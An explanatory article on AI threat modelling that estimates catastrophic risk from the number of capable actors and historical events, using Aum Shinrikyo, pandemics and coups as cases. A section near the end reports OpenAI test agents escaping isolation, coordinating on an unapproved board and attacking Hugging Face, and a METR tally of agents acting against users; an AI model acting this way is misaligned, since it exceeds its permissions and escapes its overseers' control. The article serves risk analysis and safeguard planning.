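# AI threat modelling: estimating catastrophic risk from historical events and from the number of people able to cause them

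## What AI threat modelling is and why it turns to history

AI threat modelling is the study of how artificial intelligence could contribute to a catastrophe, how likely that is and how much harm would follow. It helps people decide how much to spend on safeguards, often before an AI system goes on sale. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) wrote that, in principle, safeguards should reduce the expected damage (its probability multiplied by its size) by more than they cost, including the benefits people forgo when a company delays or restricts a useful system. Applying this test requires estimates of probability and size, but there is no record of AI-enabled catastrophes on which to base them.

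Insurers can price house fires because houses burn every year, which gives them a record to estimate from. Karnofsky's *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (2025) describes many potential AI risks that have not emerged yet but could emerge quickly. Estimating these risks from their own record would mean waiting until a catastrophe had happened.

A long period without a disaster is only weak evidence of how likely one is. If some kind of disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of fifty years without one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, it is about 95%. Fifty years without a disaster therefore do little to distinguish between two risks that differ tenfold. They are still evidence against a high rate, and Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years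 sets an upper bound on that risk. But that bound comes from a period when few people had expert help, and AI may give such help to many more.

One way to work around the missing record is to ask experts for the probability. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The study's definition of catastrophe included events with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Such estimates are hard to examine because two experts who both say 10% may have different events in mind, and a reader who thinks 10% is too high has no specific step in the reasoning to dispute.

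AI companies mostly measure what their models can do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capability score can be used in a risk estimate but cannot replace one. The score leaves out who would use the capability, against whom, and how that would lead to harm.

### The approach Karnofsky described

Karnofsky wrote his 2024 paper as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he explained that he had come from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy to study, among other things, which AI capabilities might increase the risk of a global catastrophe. The 2024 paper proposed "tripwire capabilities" that would trigger strong safeguards under "if-then commitments" made in advance. To choose them,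 he needed a way to judge which capabilities could lead to very large damage.

He reported that a small number of people were exploring the question under the name of AI threat modelling, and that many of them tried to ground speculative risks in past events. They would study historical catastrophes, then try to quantify how the risk of similar events would change if more actors could cause them. He gave access to AI "advisers" as an example of what might enable more actors to do so.

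The reasoning behind the adviser comes from an earlier paper, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), which starts from the claim that some people already have the expertise to produce a chemical or biological weapon on a modest budget. They are a small share of the population, and few of them would ever want to do so. An expert might also be able to guide a relative novice remotely. If an AI model could give the same guidance, everyone with access to it would have such a guide, and the number of people able to cause a catastrophe would multiply even if nobody's motives changed.

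Each step is open to challenge. Karnofsky acknowledged in a note that experts disagree about how easy biological weapons are to produce, and he said researchers were still testing the claim about remote guidance. He added that the risk depends on society's defences as well as on AI, because tight enough controls on key materials and technologies could prevent even people with expert advice from obtaining such weapons.

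History is useful for modelling threats from an AI adviser because the adviser gives people expertise that human experts already have. Past cases in which skilled people tried to cause mass harm, and mostly failed or did less damage than they hoped, help show what a newly skilled person might do. These cases would be a much weaker guide to an AI system that did things no human can do.

Karnofsky attached two caveats. In no case had threat modelling yet produced an in-depth public report. And it would never be as rigorous or conclusive as one would like, so that judgement calls about likelihood and about tolerable risk, by companies and policymakers among others, would inevitably play a large role. Statistics on past catastrophes, he wrote, do not translate straightforwardly into the likelihood and magnitude of future AI risks. He wanted analysts to combine historical cases with other evidence,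 such as:

- forecasts from panels of specialists and of superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts);
- experiments in which a human expert plays the part of a future AI adviser;
- models with explicit assumptions, on the pattern of the estimates economists make of the social cost of carbon.

The second caveat still applies, but the first is out of date. GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI governance, set up a Threat Modelling Team in 2025, and *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) provided the first detailed public example.

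Karnofsky disclosed in both of his 2024 papers that he is married to the president of the AI company Anthropic and has financial exposure, through his spouse, to both Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI. It is hard to say which way this would push an estimate, because both companies would pay for stricter safeguards but might also gain if strict rules held back smaller rivals. This is another reason to prefer a method whose assumptions outsiders can see and change.

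### The basic terms

Definitions of "threat model" vary in scope. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) defines it as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe, whether or not anyone intends the harm. Touzet and colleagues treat threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that usually involves an adversary who means to do damage. The adviser case fits both definitions, and both require a specific chain of events. "AI will help terrorists" is too vague to estimate, but an analyst can assess each step separately in "an AI system guides a science graduate through a task that only specialists could do before, and the graduate then uses the result to cause harm".

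Bales also distinguishes threat models that include arguments for their assumptions about the future from conditional ones, which describe what would follow if their assumptions were true. Estimates about AI advisers are usually conditional. They describe how much the risk would rise if a system as helpful as a human expert existed and many people could use it. Researchers can make such an estimate before the system exists, without predicting when it will arrive. Bales compares this approach to that of NASA engineers, who study how a mission could plausibly fail without having to show that it will.

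| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A stated chain of events by which AI could lead to a catastrophe, specific enough for an analyst to assess each link | A shopkeeper's account of how a thief could get in over the back wall and through the skylight |
| AI adviser | An AI system that guides a person through a task as a human expert would | An electrician on a video call who talks a householder through a repair |
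| Capable actor | A person or group who could cause the event in question if they tried | Anyone in town who can pick a lock, including the honest locksmith |
| Uplift | The increase in a person's chance of success that comes from using an AI system rather than other available tools | A learner has a 60% chance of passing the driving test with an instructor and 40% with books and videos, an uplift of 20 percentage points |
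| Marginal risk | The risk with the AI system available minus the risk without it | The fires that a new type of heater adds to those a town would have had anyway |
| Reference class | The past events that an analyst treats as comparable to the one in question | The drivers of the same age and with similar cars whose claims an insurer consults before pricing a new policy |
| Base rate | How often events in a reference class have occurred, per year or per opportunity | Two burglaries a year in a street of 100 houses, or 2% per house |

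Uplift is how much AI raises one person's chance of succeeding if they try to cause harm, while marginal risk is how much it raises the risk to society. Marginal risk therefore depends on who gets the uplift. A small uplift may add a good deal of risk if it goes to the few people who would try to cause harm, while even a large one adds none if it goes only to people who never would.

### The formula

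The simplest version of the estimate multiplies four quantities:

Expected annual harm = capable actors × attempt rate × chance that an attempt succeeds × average harm

The expected harm per year is E = N × a × s × H, where N is the number of capable actors, a is the share of them who try in a given year, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the average harm per catastrophe. N × a is then the number of attempts a year, and N × a × s is the expected number of catastrophes a year. When N × a × s is far below one, it nearly equals the probability of at least one catastrophe that year. At higher values, the probability is lower than the expected number because several catastrophes can happen in the same year. If attempts are independent, the probability is about 1 − e^(−N×a×s).

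Other risk analysts divide the problem in similar ways. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) divides risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and threat into intent and capability. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI multiply the number of actors carrying out a type of attack by the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage. Their count starts with people who already attack. Starting instead with everyone who could attack isolates the number that an AI adviser would change most directly.

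An analyst could split each of the four terms further, but Murray and colleagues describe a trade-off. Smaller pieces are easier to estimate and make it easier to see where a safeguard would help most. However, every split forces the analyst to specify particular routes to harm and so to miss others. Experts who estimate the pieces separately may also each imagine a different event, in which case the product of their estimates doesn't correspond to any coherent scenario.

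The historical record is mainly useful for estimating three of the four terms. Known plots give some idea of how often people with the necessary skills try to cause mass harm, how often those plots failed indicates the chance of success, and the casualties and costs of past disasters indicate the average harm. The record can also help estimate the number of capable actors before AI, but the number after AI has to be estimated from evidence about what people can do with an AI system's help.

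AI may change the other terms too. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion to the study by Murray and colleagues, uses "uplift" in a wider sense that covers three kinds: a higher chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and access to bigger and better-defended victims.

The terms also affect one another. People who become capable only because of an AI adviser may be less interested in the subject and less skilled than the experts who were already capable, which would lower the average attempt rate and the average chance of success. Righetti, for instance, gives people with less training a lower attempt rate, then raises it once AI help is available, since more people will try a task that looks feasible. Attackers also learn. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phishing campaign (fraudulent messages that trick people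 into giving up passwords) in which a hundred failures shape the next attempt, so a model that treats attempts as independent understates the chance of eventual success. Defenders learn too. Karnofsky expects that early cases of AI-enabled fraud would lead banks to invest in detection before the losses grew very large.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 1,000 people could carry out an act of sabotage, one in 1,000 of them tries in a given year, one attempt in 100 succeeds, and a success causes $1 billion in damage on average. There would then be, on average, one attempt a year and one success a century, for an expected annual harm of $10 million.

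Suppose an AI adviser raises the number of capable people from 1,000 to 10,000. If nothing else changes, the expected harm also rises tenfold, to $100 million. But if the 9,000 newcomers are one-tenth as likely to try as the original 1,000 and half as likely to succeed, they make 0.9 attempts a year, each with a 1-in-200 chance of success, and add only $4.5 million to the expected harm. The analyst calculates the expected harm separately for each group and adds the results.

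The adviser may also help the original thousand. If it doubles their chance of success, the expected harm from them rises from $10 million to $20 million.

| Case | Capable actors | Attempts a year | Successes a year | Expected annual harm | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI adviser | 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 | $10 million | – |
| Ten times as many capable people, all alike | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | $100 million | $90 million |
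| Newcomers try less often and succeed less often | 10,000 | 1.9 | 0.0145 | $14.5 million | $4.5 million |
| As above, and the original group succeeds twice as often | 10,000 | 1.9 | 0.0245 | $24.5 million | $14.5 million |

The number of capable people is the same in the last three rows, yet the marginal risk varies by a factor of twenty. Multiplying the old risk by ten would greatly overstate the new risk if the newcomers were as reluctant and inept as the third row assumes. In the last row, about two-thirds of the added risk comes from people who were already capable, and a study that counted only newcomers would miss that share.

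### The order of the work

An analyst first chooses a threat that suits the method, then studies the historical record of comparable events. The next two steps are harder. The analyst estimates how many people an AI adviser would make capable of causing such an event, and how many of those people would try. The analyst then multiplies the terms, using ranges instead of single numbers, and submits the result to outside experts and forecasters. The estimate goes to the people who decide on safeguards only after this review.

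## Choosing a threat that the method fits

Before estimating risk, an analyst has to specify who would cause the harm, what event they would cause, what kind of harm would follow and what the AI system would contribute. Righetti's estimate for GovAI, for example, covers only epidemics caused by lone actors (individuals or very small groups acting without direction from an organisation or a state). The term "AI misuse" leaves all four open, so anyone estimating its total risk would have no single population to count or set of past events to consult.

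Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* sorts the catastrophes people could cause with very advanced AI into four groups: wars, totalitarian takeovers, the decay of institutions and infrastructure, and futures that fall far short of what was possible even though no obvious disaster occurs. A handful of governments could start the wars, whereas the decay could come from millions of people using AI in ordinary ways without meaning any harm. The remedies can also conflict, since surveillance meant to stop terrorists could help a state become totalitarian.

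Martin rated each scenario from 1 to 10 for likelihood and severity, and described the ratings as initial intuition. The work built on a 2019 survey that asked researchers for the probabilities of five AI scenarios and a sixth category, "other". The median answer for "other" was 20%, and researchers' median confidence in their own estimates was 2 out of 7. Researchers therefore placed a substantial share of the probability outside the named scenarios, where an analyst has no chain of events to assess.

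### How large the harm has to be

Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. An analyst applying this criterion has to put numbers on "nontrivial" and "substantial". If they meant 1% and 10%, for instance, both halves would set the same threshold of $1 billion in expected damage.

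A biological catastrophe could easily pass the test. Karnofsky cited a United Nations estimate that COVID-19 cost trillions of dollars in lost economic output. Dollar figures work less well for harms such as election manipulation, which he kept on his list although he found the damage hard to quantify.

He also left out threats that quick, cheap measures could remove, because dealing with them doesn't require costly commitments years ahead. He mostly considered abilities that at least some humans already have, which suits a method that relies on history. He pictured the AI system as a remote worker who can converse, write code and use the internet but cannot be physically present.

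Karnofsky drew up the list after talking to staff at AI companies, the American and British AI safety institutes and outside specialists. He and several collaborators then made rough estimates of the damage from each threat, with and without strong safeguards. He said further analysis might shorten or expand the list.

### Six candidate capabilities

Karnofsky's list has six candidate tripwire capabilities. AI mainly adds capable actors in only one of them.

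| Capability | Who gains most | What AI mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on a basic chemical or biological weapon | People with a college education but no relevant expertise | Adds capable actors |
| Helping to develop advanced chemical or biological weapons | State programmes with moderate resources | Strengthens existing actors |
| Raising cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services | State programmes with moderate resources | Strengthens existing actors |
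| Finding or exploiting valuable software flaws much faster | Attackers and defenders who already do this work | Strengthens existing actors on both sides |
| Making professional persuasion much cheaper | Political campaigns and others who try to change people's views | Lowers the cost of an existing activity |
| Automating or greatly speeding up AI research | AI developers | Brings other capabilities forward |

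"Basic" in the first row means that nobody has invented a new kind of weapon. This kind of adviser mainly raises N, the number of capable actors in the formula.

The second and third capabilities would barely change the number of actors, because AI would let a second-tier state programme do what only the best could do before. In the fourth case, AI might find flaws faster than any human, but software developers could use the same system to find and repair flaws before attackers exploited them. The danger arises if flaws are discovered faster than developers can repair them. Karnofsky thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker for the two cyber capabilities than for some of the others, although past cyberattacks provide damage figures for a separate estimate.

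Persuasion is difficult to model as a series of attempts because the harm may build up over many campaigns, with no single event to count. If AI companies ban political persuasion, they could make the harm worse by giving most of the advantage to people willing to break the rules. But allowing it may make it easier to convert money and computing power into political power.

Automated AI research would affect all the other estimates. Karnofsky estimated that the top research teams each had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers, and that an AI system that could do their work might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more. Progress might then speed up so much that an estimate based on current AI abilities would soon be out of date. He called the most serious consequences, such as AI systems escaping human control, speculative and highly debatable.

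### Spreading an ability and raising the ceiling

Researchers distinguished the spread of existing abilities from the creation of new ones before Karnofsky made his list. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) argues that language models could make existing knowledge accessible to more people, while specialised biological design tools could raise the "ceiling of capabilities", the most that anyone can do. The two can combine, giving more people access to abilities that nobody had before. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) also discusses the ceiling separately from access to expertise.

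*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) offers some evidence of spreading, concluding that language models can expand the pool of people with access to biological expertise. Novices who used the models performed much better on biology tasks, often as well as experts or better. But these were computer tasks, and the interim report cautions that information alone is not enough to cause biological harm. The number of people who could complete every step may therefore grow much less than the number who could complete the steps in the study.

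Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says the risk depends on whom AI tools help most. It describes the average American mass shooter as someone without particular expertise or resources. But help for novices may become harder to separate from help for skilled people. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer that he expects AI agents to run specialised biological tools for users and explain the results in plain language.

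An estimate that covers only the spread of existing abilities gives a lower bound on the total added risk. Suppose that experts try as often as before, and write the marginal risk as:

ΔE = N₁a₁s₁H₁ + N₀a₀(s₀′H₀′ − s₀H₀) + X

The first term is the expected annual harm from newcomers, the people whom AI makes capable. The second is the extra harm from existing experts, whose chance of success and average harm change from s₀ and H₀ to s₀′ and H₀′ when they use AI. X is the change in harm from everything outside the count, such as AI systems acting by themselves. An analyst who looks only at newcomers estimates the first term, and the marginal risk is at least that large as long as the other two terms add up to zero or more.

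The omitted terms can be as large as the one the analyst estimates. In the invented sabotage example, 9,000 reluctant and less skilled newcomers added $4.5 million a year to the expected harm. Suppose AI also enabled ten of the original thousand experts to cause $50 billion of damage per success instead of $1 billion. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying in a given year, and 1 in 100 attempts succeeded, the increase in damage would add 10 × 0.001 × 0.01 × $49 billion, or $4.9 million a year, which is more than the newcomers added.

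The bound can fail if AI helps defenders so much that existing experts succeed less often than before, because the second term is then negative and may outweigh the others. It can also fail if the analyst has overestimated the number of newcomers or how often they try. When the bound holds, it is more useful for justifying a safeguard than for rejecting one. If preventing the harm from newcomers is worth more than the safeguard costs, the analyst does not need the other terms. Otherwise, risks outside the estimate may still justify the safeguard.

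### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

A broader scheme helps to locate what the count leaves out. In its report of May 2026, the Federation of American Scientists used a formula that is common in national security work:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers the actors who could cause harm, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses in technology, institutions or infrastructure that let them succeed. Consequence is the resulting harm, including any that spreads from one system to another. In the four-part formula, threat corresponds roughly to the number of capable actors and their attempt rate, vulnerability to the chance of success, and consequence to the average harm.

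The scheme draws attention to ways of reducing risk without reducing the number of people who could cause harm. The Federation gives the example of the Cold War, when hotlines and early-warning protocols made governments less vulnerable to misreading each other, and arms treaties sought to limit the consequences of a war by limiting arsenals. These measures did not take away any country's ability to build nuclear weapons.

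The Federation warned against treating the formula as a literal equation, because its terms, like those of the four-part formula, affect one another. Suppose a country has ten power plants. Nine would withstand any attack, and the tenth would fail in half of the attacks on it. The average vulnerability is 5%, but an attacker who knows which plant is weak has a 50% chance of success. Multiplying the threat by the average vulnerability would understate the risk tenfold.

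AI can change all three terms at once by making attackers more capable, adding complexity that hides weaknesses in the systems people depend on, and shortening the time available to respond. The Federation also distinguished between two views of where the threat comes from. On the "normal technology" view, it comes from people who use AI. On the "autonomous power" view, advanced AI systems may themselves become threats, and weak oversight could turn a system into one. A count of capable people fits only the first view.

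### State weapons programmes

Few states could run an advanced weapons programme, and the important question is how strong each could become. Karnofsky worried that a government working in secret might find it easier and less risky to use AI than to recruit top human experts. Many more states might then secretly develop weapons of mass destruction, which could increase the risk of war or accidental use.

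An analyst could still apply the method to this threat by defining a capable actor as a state able to match a well-resourced team of top experts as of 2023, the standard Karnofsky used. If AI brought ten more states up to that standard, N would rise by ten. But the attempt rate would be hard to interpret, because governments often acquire weapons to deter rivals and never use them, and the harm may come from an accident or the unplanned escalation of a crisis. Past plots by lone actors would be little help in estimating the likelihood of either.

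Measuring how much AI improves a programme makes more sense. Karnofsky pointed to the Nth Country Experiment as a precedent. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, challenged physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information, to assess the risk that such weapons would spread to more countries. For AI, he proposed testing whether it enables people with the skills of second-tier programme staff to complete safe tasks that normally require top experts.

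Rivalry between states also creates a danger that does not depend on uplift, so an estimate based on what AI adds to a weapons programme would miss it. The Federation of American Scientists noted that outsiders have difficulty verifying what a country's military AI can do. In a crisis, a government may assume the worst about a rival's systems and escalate, even if those systems are unreliable.

### Coups that need fewer people

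Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, so the number of possible actors is again small. Unlike a novice who needs an AI adviser's expertise, a general may know exactly how to seize power and still fail because too few soldiers will follow.

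Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Forethought describes people's reluctance to obey illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. Replacing those people with AI systems that obey a single leader would weaken or remove that check.

Suppose, for illustration, that a plot needs 20 people, each has a 90% chance of agreeing to take part, and a single refusal ends it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If AI systems replace 18 of them, the chance rises to 0.9², or 81%. The plot is then nearly seven times as likely to get past this stage, although nobody has gained any expertise. Real plotters do not decide independently, however. Soldiers in mature democracies are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, so a shift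 in what they expect of one another could change many decisions at once.

Forethought identifies three developments that would increase the risk:

- institutions replace their staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader;
- someone builds AI systems with a secret loyalty that inspectors fail to detect;
- a few people gain exclusive access to AI with exceptional abilities in areas such as strategy, weapons development and hacking.

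The first two matter only if governments or armed forces use such systems. The third could be dangerous even if they don't, because a small group might use the systems to build its own military force or plan a more conventional coup.

More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010, or over three a year. But the plotters needed human supporters, a condition AI would change. Coups have also become less common in recent decades and have always been rare in mature democracies, so the overall rate is a poor guide to the risk in countries where advanced AI would make the most difference. Failed coups may be more informative if we can tell from them how often refusals to cooperate stopped the plotters.

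The argument depends on AI far more advanced than the systems of April 2025, when Forethought published it. The scenarios in which AI replaces an army also require robots or other machines that can do a soldier's work. Forethought acknowledged broad disagreement about whether and when AI will surpass human experts, and expected armed forces to be cautious about full automation. But it worried that competition between countries, or a crisis, would lead armed forces to deploy such systems before adequate safeguards existed.

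Preventing a coup can also require different safeguards from those used for AI advisers. The risk from advisers grows as more people gain access to a dangerous capability, while the risk of a coup grows as fewer people have access to powerful AI. Forethought recommended sharing general strategic and intellectual capabilities with the public where possible, and otherwise with many people in AI companies, oversight bodies and government. An analyst who modelled only the risk from advisers might recommend limiting the strongest systems to a few trusted people without noticing that this could make a coup easier.

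### AI agents acting without instruction

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to by a human attacker. An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human direction. Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been testing advanced models in what it called "a highly isolated environment". The models escaped, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of their goal in the test.

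METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for catastrophic risks, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 1,200 agents communicated on the board despite measures to keep them apart, and about 700 later took part in the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026).

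The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and restricted it to the week of the attack on Hugging Face, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months. OpenAI's own report covered the whole period in less depth. It called the episode the first known case of a group of automated agents "acting offensively without authorization".

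An analyst who estimated the risk of this event from the number of capable people would have arrived at zero, because no person attempted it. An estimate for AI agents needs a different starting point, such as the number of times companies run them on demanding tasks. The analyst would then estimate how often agents go beyond their instructions, how often the barriers around them fail, and how much harm follows when those barriers fail.

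Some evidence for such an estimate is beginning to appear. A METR report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Calculating a base rate would also require the number of runs in which such incidents could have happened. The known cases may be incomplete too, since companies in the United States report such incidents voluntarily, as Representative Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express.

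An analyst would also do better to count the attack on Hugging Face as one event than as 700 independent attempts, and to estimate separately how many agents such an event might involve. The agents shared plans, so their decisions to join were connected, and a fault in one set of barriers could let them all reach the outside world at once.

People could also use similar technology to cause breaches deliberately. Geo News reported that Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, said breaches of this kind were possible with technology available well beyond the leading AI laboratories. Counting the people able to do this makes sense for deliberate misuse, but that threat needs a separate estimate from the one for agents that act without instruction.

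### When to use the method

The Federation of American Scientists recommended that policymakers ask of any proposal who or what the relevant actor is, what kind of risk it addresses, and which arguments and historical reference classes it relies on. They should also ask what evidence would support or challenge the claimed risk, and whether it would arrive in time to change course. For a method that counts capable people, those questions lead to the following checks:

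- Does the harm require a person or group who intends it? If an AI system could cause it without instruction, the analyst should count runs of the system instead.
- Is a lack of expertise the main obstacle for people who would want to cause the harm? An AI adviser may do little for someone who lacks money, materials or willing collaborators.
- Would AI give many people an ability that some already have? If it would mainly strengthen a few actors, the analyst should estimate how much stronger they would become.
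- Are there past events, including failed attempts, that would probably have unfolded in a similar way if the people involved had learned from an AI adviser?
- Could a single success cause damage on the scale of Karnofsky's criterion?
- Is there evidence that would change the estimate, and could researchers obtain it before someone has to decide on safeguards?

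## Reading the historical record

Past events can help an analyst estimate the average harm, the attempt rate and the chance of success, but a single event seldom helps with all three. A pandemic that nobody intended is good evidence of how much harm an epidemic can do, but no evidence of how often people try to start one.

### How bad: the cost of pandemics

Figures for the total number of COVID-19 deaths differ by a factor of three, even though governments counted deaths as they happened. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated in *World Health Statistics 2026* that there were 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, while countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths. Excess deaths are those above the number expected from past trends, so they include people who died because the pandemic disrupted their health care. The higher figure is a little under 0.3% of the world's population.

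Karnofsky took his economic figures from a paper on pandemic preparation by the economist Rachel Glennerster and two colleagues. They cited forecasts that COVID-19 would reduce world economic output by $13.8 trillion by 2024, compared with pre-pandemic forecasts. Disruption to schools would cost another $10–17 trillion in future productivity and earnings. They also cited estimates that the 1918 influenza pandemic killed 2% of the world's population and reduced GDP by 6%. The same share of today's population would be about 160 million people.

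An epidemic with one-hundredth of COVID-19's effect on output would still cost $138 billion, enough to pass Karnofsky's $100 billion test. But if an analyst uses the losses from COVID-19 as the average harm, a "success" in the formula must mean starting a pandemic of that size. Most outbreaks never become pandemics, so combining the chance of causing a small outbreak with the cost of COVID-19 would greatly overstate the risk.

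### How often: lists of attacks

Databases of terrorist attacks omit many attempts. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used a database of 13,274 attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007, each of which killed at least one person. That suits a study of how deadly attacks are, but an analyst estimating how often people attempt attacks also needs the attempts that killed nobody. Clauset and Woodard noted that chemical and biological attacks have been rare at all sizes.

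In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the non-proliferation scholar Philipp Bleek gives a narrower count of only two known cases in which people outside a government tried to make a biological weapon and spread it through the air. One was the programme of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, in the early 1990s, and the other was the contaminated letters sent to American media and politicians in 2001.

Two programmes in, say, fifty years would be a rate of 4% a year. But the cult released biological material several times, so counting releases instead of programmes would give a much higher rate. Either unit is acceptable if the analyst also uses it for the chance of success. The formula also uses attempts per capable actor, as in the GovAI model, so the analyst also needs to count the people who could have tried and did not.

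### Why attempts fail: Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there and offices in three other countries. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first taught that he and his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. Bleek thinks the 1990 parliamentary election triggered this last change. The cult spent millions of dollars on the election for a token number of votes, and it was willing to spend millions more on weapons.

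The biological programme appears to have harmed no one. However, members killed 13 people and injured thousands in a chemical attack on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, according to *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023).

Aum can be recorded as a success or a failure, depending on how success is defined. Karnofsky described its chemical and biological projects as ultimately unsuccessful, whereas Bleek called the chemical attacks successful. The subway attack killed people but did not start the apocalyptic war that Asahara wanted. Analysts should define success before counting cases, because changing the definition afterwards could make the success rate for the same history either 0% or 100%.

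Much of the evidence about the biological weapons programme comes from interviews that Danzig, Sageman and colleagues conducted for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012) with senior members of the cult, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical weapons, and apparently nobody had questioned these members in detail about the biological ones before. The accounts are therefore recollections of events from well over a decade earlier, and they are consistent with at least three explanations of why the programme failed.

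One explanation is a lack of expertise. The head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and virology, and another senior member was a doctor, but Bleek says the head lacked tacit knowledge of the work, meaning skill that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said biological work takes a "hands-on feel", while a trained person can make chemical weapons by following a recipe.

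If this explanation is right, an AI adviser might have removed much of the obstacle. Karnofsky imagined an expert who advises a novice during the work by exchanging pictures and video, which could make up for some lack of practice. How much is uncertain, because novices with language models matched experts in experiments that involved computer tasks and no manual work.

Bleek gave at least as much weight to poor organisation. Members looked into earthquake machines and plasma guns, bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium, and rarely stayed with a technical problem for long. They began large-scale production without evidence that their material was dangerous, and continued after their own tests had shown no effect. They already had good reason to think the material didn't work, so an adviser telling them so would not have been enough. Somebody would have had to persuade Asahara, whose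 whims seem to have set the programme's direction. But a lone actor with a good adviser would have no leader to persuade and no staff to manage, so AI might remove this obstacle by making the organisation unnecessary.

The third explanation is secrecy. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers, presumably because the police could have traced the purchases after an attack. When police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land deal in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, although the police did not know about them. An AI adviser could not have hidden the buildings or supplied materials. It might have reduced the number of outsiders the cult had to approach, but the cult's conversations with it could have become evidence.

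Bleek considered Aum's failure overdetermined, meaning that if the cult had cleared one hurdle, others would probably have stopped it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plot has to clear four hurdles and has a 20% chance at each. Its overall chance of success is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. An adviser who raises the chance at one hurdle to 90% raises the overall chance only to 0.72%. If the adviser does the same at all four, the overall chance rises to 66%. Aum's failure is therefore some reassurance about an AI system that helps with a single hurdle, but much less about one that helps with every hurdle.

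Repeated failure did not deter the cult either. It tried again, and turned to chemical weapons when the biological ones did not work. Kallenborn and Ackerman warn more generally that failed attempts may be a biased sample, because a successful plot might share few of their characteristics.

### Choosing a reference class

Aum is one case, and a base rate requires a reference class of similar past events. The more closely those events have to resemble the one in question, the fewer there are. An analyst can use thousands of terrorist attacks, most of them with guns and bombs, or only two biological programmes.

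Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, chose a very broad class of events in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. He then counted the events that had killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade. He found 17, and the 11 since 1500 give a rate of about 2% a year.

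Steinhardt estimated a rate of 0.2% a year for events that killed at least 10% of humanity. Between these two thresholds, the rate is roughly inversely proportional to the share killed, so catastrophes ten times as deadly happen about a tenth as often. The last column below uses the formula 1 − e^(−25 × rate).

| Share of humanity killed, within a decade | Rate per year | Average interval | Chance of at least one in 25 years |
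|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.1% | 8% | 12.5 years | 86% |
| At least 1% | 2% | 50 years | 39% |
| At least 10% | 0.2% | 500 years | 5% |

COVID-19, at just under 0.3%, belongs only in the first row. An analyst who started from the 2% rate for an event like COVID-19 would be using a rate that is off by a factor of four.

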